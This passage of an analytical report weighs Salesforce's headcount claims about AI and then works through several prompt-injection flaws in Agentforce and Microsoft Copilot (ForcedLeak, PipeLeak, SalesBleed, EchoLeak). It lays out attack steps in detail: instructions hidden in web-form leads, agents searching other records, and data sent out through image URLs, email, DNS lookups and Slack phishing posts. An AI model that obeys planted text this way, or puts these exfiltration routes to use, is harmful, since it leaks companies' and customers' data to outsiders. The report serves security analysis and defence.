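If AI had taken over 30% of a fixed amount of work, Salesforce could have managed with about 23,000 fewer people, but it grew instead. The 30% claim could still be true in some sense if agents mostly do work that nobody did before, rather than taking work from staff. Sales is the best example. Benioff says that staff never called back tens of millions of leads over the company's history, and that agents worked through 220,000 leads in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, producing $42 million in potential sales.

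On the May 2026 call, Washington gave a more specific and much smaller figure, saying that Slackbot, the AI assistant in Slack, was saving employees 3.8 million hours a year. Spread over 83,334 people, that is about 46 hours each, or roughly 2% of a 2,000-hour working year. Slackbot is one of several AI tools at the company, but Washington called it the fastest-adopted in Salesforce's history.

### Four explanations

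Automation probably explains part of the fall in support staff. The help-site agent answers millions of questions, and a company that receives fewer cases can leave some vacancies unfilled. The case that automation also reduces the need for engineers has become stronger as coding tools have improved. The evidence does not support the simpler account that Agentforce did the work of 4,000 people and Salesforce cut their jobs.

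Some of the restraint in hiring looks like a correction for earlier over-hiring. Headcount rose by 40% in the two years to January 2023, and that month Benioff announced that about 10% of staff would lose their jobs. "We hired too many people", he wrote in a letter to employees quoted by Martin. By Benioff's account, engineering had doubled in about five years. A company might well pause hiring after that, with or without AI. Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the company as a whole, because by 2026 its workforce had passed the 2023 peak.

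The best-documented change is the shift towards sales. Benioff said in January 2026 that he had "changed the employee mix", and in May that headcount was growing mostly in sales. AI is a cause of this too, but largely because Salesforce has a new AI product to sell. Benioff says he is hiring salespeople because customers need someone to explain the product. Money saved on support can pay for the new salespeople even if the agents are only moderately good.

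Salesforce sells customer service agents, so it also benefits when buyers hear that its own support department needs 4,000 fewer people. Benioff was open about this in January 2025, when he told Evans that Salesforce would deploy agents in its own departments and "by doing that we'll motivate our customers". The 4,000 figure may still be accurate, but this incentive is a good reason not to accept it without a breakdown, especially since the company's own spokesperson gave a more modest account.

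## The ForcedLeak flaw and what it demonstrated

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce that let an outsider copy data from a company's CRM system by filling in a form on its website. Noma Security, an Israeli start-up, found the flaw in July 2025 and disclosed it on 25 September, after Salesforce had blocked the route used to send the data out. The attacker did not need a password, but the attack worked only if an employee asked an agent about a new sales lead, which is an ordinary part of the job.

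The attack used indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in data so that an AI system follows them when it reads the data. The attacker never talks to the agent, whereas in direct prompt injection they type the instructions into the chat. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) lists documents, tool results, tickets and web pages as possible hiding places. The purpose of ForcedLeak was exfiltration, or sending data out of a system to someone not entitled to it.

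### From a web form to the attacker's server

The entry point for the attack was Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that lets companies put a form on a public website. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how conference attendees or people who have seen an advertisement can enter their details, which the system saves as a lead record. Anyone can write in the form because it is meant to collect enquiries from strangers.

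The Hacker News (2025) divides the attack into five steps. First, the attacker submits the form with instructions hidden in the Description field. Noma chose this field because it accepts long entries. Its limit, according to Paganini (2025) in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, is 42,000 characters, enough for about 7,000 words of English. At this step, no safeguard checked the text before it reached an agent.

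Next, an employee asks Agentforce about the lead. According to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Noma looked for a question that sounded like a normal business request and would make the agent process the Description field. A real attacker could not choose the employee's words, so the attack would probably fail sometimes. But submitting a form takes almost no effort, and an attacker could try again or target many companies. The employee did nothing wrong, and no safeguard could reasonably have depended on how they phrased the question.

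In the third step, the agent follows both the employee's request and the hidden instructions. The model had no reliable way to tell which came from someone authorized to instruct it. The limits on the agent's job did not prevent this either. In an earlier test, the agent had answered Noma's general-knowledge questions, which were unrelated to Salesforce data. Noma's hidden text mixed similar harmless questions with the harmful request.

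The agent then searched the CRM for other leads' email addresses. It already had permission to read lead records, so it did not have to break any access control. Agentforce lacked a limit on scope that would have stopped a question about one lead from setting off a search through all of them.

Finally, the hidden instructions make the agent end its reply with an image from an outside server and write the email addresses into the image's URL. When the employee's browser displays the reply, it requests the image without anyone clicking, and the server records the URL containing the stolen data. Noma set up a server on Amazon's cloud service to log these requests.

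Browsers have a defence against this trick called a Content Security Policy, an allowlist that a website sends with its pages to limit which other sites they may contact. Salesforce's policy still listed my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5. Browsers then treated Noma's server as part of Salesforce and sent it the data. According to Noma, exfiltration "would have been impossible" without this gap.

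### Six weeks to a fix

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from producing links to addresses outside an approved list. The change was mandatory. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed to that list or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

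When Noma published its findings, Salesforce said it was aware of the flaw and had released patches to keep agents' output from reaching untrusted addresses. It called the security landscape for prompt injection "a complex and evolving area". Salesforce did not say in the statement whether anyone had used the flaw to steal data.

The fix does not remove hidden instructions already stored in lead records, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious entries. A lead planted in August 2025 could still be in the database years later, when a newer agent with different permissions reads it.

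ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws and classes scores of 9.0 or higher as critical. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the flaw was first rated 9.1. The score is based on how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much harm could follow, not on how many companies are exposed or whether an attack has taken place.

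### A working attack, but no known theft

In its own test environment, with Web-to-Lead switched on, Noma showed that the whole attack route worked, from the public form to a server outside Salesforce. Noma did not take data from a Salesforce customer, and it reported no success rate for the attack when employees phrase their questions differently.

Noma also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells security for AI agents and, according to SecurityWeek, had recently raised $100 million. This interest is a reason for caution about its broader warnings, such as the claim that a discovery like this can prevent "millions in potential breach damages". It gives little reason to doubt the flaw itself, because Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days and then imposed a change on all its Agentforce customers.

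A real theft might have been hard to notice, because the data would have gone to a domain on Salesforce's own allowlist. Still, there is some evidence that nobody had stolen data through this domain. An attacker would have needed to own it to receive the data, and it was still for sale when Noma found it. Someone could have bought it earlier and let it lapse again, but that seems unlikely. This does not rule out attacks that began with the same form and sent the data out another way.

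### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, called the attack a "classic lethal trifecta" bug. This is his term for the dangerous combination of an AI system being able to read private data, read text from untrusted people, and send information out. A stranger's message can direct an agent with all three abilities to send private records to the stranger, which the agent could not do if it had no way to send information out.

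Agentforce had all three in this case. It could read CRM records, read form entries, and send data out through an image request. The first two are hard to remove from an agent that handles leads, since it has to read what potential customers write and look up company records to respond. Salesforce restricted the third. According to Willison, it corrected the outdated Content Security Policy and then added Trusted URLs as a separate check on the links that agents generate.

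Neither part of the fix stops the model from obeying planted text. Salesforce acknowledged this in its alert, quoted by The Hacker News, where it described Trusted URLs as protection "after a successful prompt injection". The hidden instructions could still make the agent search for other leads' email addresses, but the agent could not send them through an unapproved link. If it had permission, the agent might also do damage that needs no link, such as changing a record.

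Web developers faced a similar problem when attackers began typing program code into forms. They can largely prevent such attacks by marking each entry as data, so that the software never runs it as code. Language models have no equally reliable marking, because instructions and data are both ordinary language. Noma recommended filters, which can catch some attacks, but attackers can reword their instructions. Honest customers also write instructions in these forms that a useful agent should act on, such as "Please send me your price list." Telling the model to be careful also helps only partly, as the confidentiality tests in CRMArena-Pro showed with older models.

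Allowlists also need regular maintenance. ForcedLeak worked because of one outdated entry, and under Trusted URLs each customer maintains its own list. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* says that Coworker, a newer product, removes web addresses by default until an administrator approves them. That is a safe starting point, but a company that connects many outside services will gradually approve many addresses. PromptArmor, a security company, advises against wildcard entries, which approve every address under a domain, as the entry for the lapsed domain did.

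### EchoLeak and the history of the image trick

The image trick was more than two years old when Noma used it. According to Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chatbot on 18 June 2023.

The closest precedent was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, a security research group, published it on 11 June 2025, about seven weeks before Noma contacted Salesforce. Text planted in an email led Copilot to send out private data. The victim did not have to click a link or open a file, and Aim Labs called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" AI vulnerability that let attackers extract data.

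Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce. Ravia said that such flaws were "endemic" to agents that use retrieval-augmented generation, as Agentforce does. The two attacks have the same structure. An outsider plants text where the assistant will retrieve it, and the assistant uses a legitimate user's access to collect the data. The main difference is that EchoLeak reached Copilot through an email, while ForcedLeak reached Agentforce through a lead form.

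Salesforce therefore had reason to expect this kind of attack. In August 2025, while Salesforce was still working on the fix, Zenity demonstrated more attacks at the Black Hat conference. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists Salesforce Einstein among the affected products, along with ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. In Salesforce's defence, it already had a rule against loading images from unknown sites. The rule failed because nobody had removed an expired domain from the list of allowed sites, a mistake that has little to do with AI.

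Microsoft's later experience suggests that patching one route leaves others open. In June 2026, researchers disclosed SearchLeak, another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that it combined three weaknesses, including one in Bing, and used trusted Microsoft domains, which made the malicious links harder for filters to detect. Unlike EchoLeak, it required the victim to click once. Microsoft has patched it.

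### PipeLeak: the same form, with email as the way out

In April 2026 Capsule Security, another security company, published PipeLeak, an attack on Agentforce that also began with a public lead form. As before, an employee asked the agent to review a lead, and the agent followed the instructions hidden in it. This time it sent the data by email, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). An allowlist of web addresses does not help when the agent has permission to send email.

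Capsule showed that the agent could send many lead records at once and, according to Claw Times, found no limit on the amount of data. One form entry could therefore expose a large part of a company's sales database.

Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection worked but told Capsule that the exfiltration was "configuration-specific". It pointed to an optional setting that makes the agent ask a person for approval before it acts. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the real problem was insecure default settings.

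Salesforce was right that configuration matters, since an agent without an email action could not have sent the records. But following up enquiries by email is one of the main jobs that Salesforce sells Agentforce for, so this configuration was not unusual. Capsule's objection to manual approval is too broad, because a company could let an agent answer routine questions alone and require approval only before the agent emails customer data.

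A rule that the agent may write only to the lead's own address would not solve the problem. An attacker who fills in the form also chooses the email address, so the rule would still let the agent send the stolen records to the attacker. It would be better to stop the agent from reading other leads' records while it is handling one lead, which would also have stopped ForcedLeak at its fourth step.

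Salesforce later moved towards Capsule's position. A spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for email actions, Claw Times reports. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also says the flaw was patched. The new default may not cover actions that customers build themselves. *Salesforce Agentforce Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, warns that custom actions can send email without confirmation unless the administrator switches it on for each action, but the assessment is undated and may predate the change.

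Capsule published a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, at the same time. Microsoft's safety system flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the data still got out. Microsoft entered the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and rated it 7.5 out of 10. ForcedLeak, which allowed a broadly similar attack, had scored 9.4, so small differences between these scores are probably a poor guide to relative danger. Salesforce had not given PipeLeak a CVE entry when Capsule published it.

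### SalesBleed: a way past the 2025 fix

Zenity published a third lead-form attack, SalesBleed, on 24 September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak. It matters more than PipeLeak for judging the original fix because it bypassed Trusted URLs, the control Salesforce had introduced in response to ForcedLeak.

The hidden instructions again arrived through Web-to-Lead. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attack evaded the control by exfiltrating data through DNS, the system computers use to find a website's location from its name. This type of attack puts stolen data in the name being looked up, so the lookup itself can deliver the data to a server the attacker controls, even if no web page loads.

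Zenity found two ways to trigger the leak without a click, according to 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. One was an image, as in ForcedLeak, and the other was the preview that Slack automatically creates for a link in a message. The agent in Zenity's test could read account records as well as leads, and the researchers had it collect company names and deal sizes, which a competitor might value more than a list of email addresses.

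The researchers also made the agent post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels. Some of the Slack actions did not ask the user for confirmation or show who had triggered the post. Employees would therefore have seen a message from Agentforce, which they had reason to trust, with no sign that an outsider had written it. An allowlist can block a link in such a message, but it can't block deceptive text that asks employees for passwords or other secrets.

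Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. 三村 reports that Zenity confirmed the last of the Slack fixes, which requires the user's approval before a post, on 21 September, three days before publication. The complete repair took 16 weeks, compared with six for ForcedLeak, but it covered more problems. Zenity says the published attack no longer works.

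Zenity warned that any agent is at risk if it reads records submitted by outsiders, displays links or images, and has access to sensitive data. These conditions are nearly the same as Willison's trifecta. Zenity sells protection against this risk, but ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed support its warning, because in all three Agentforce followed instructions in text from a public form. Each time, Salesforce responded by tightening controls on what the agent could send or do.

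Public accounts of SalesBleed do not report any real-world use, and it has no CVE entry. But Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use the same method against AI agents, though not Agentforce in particular.
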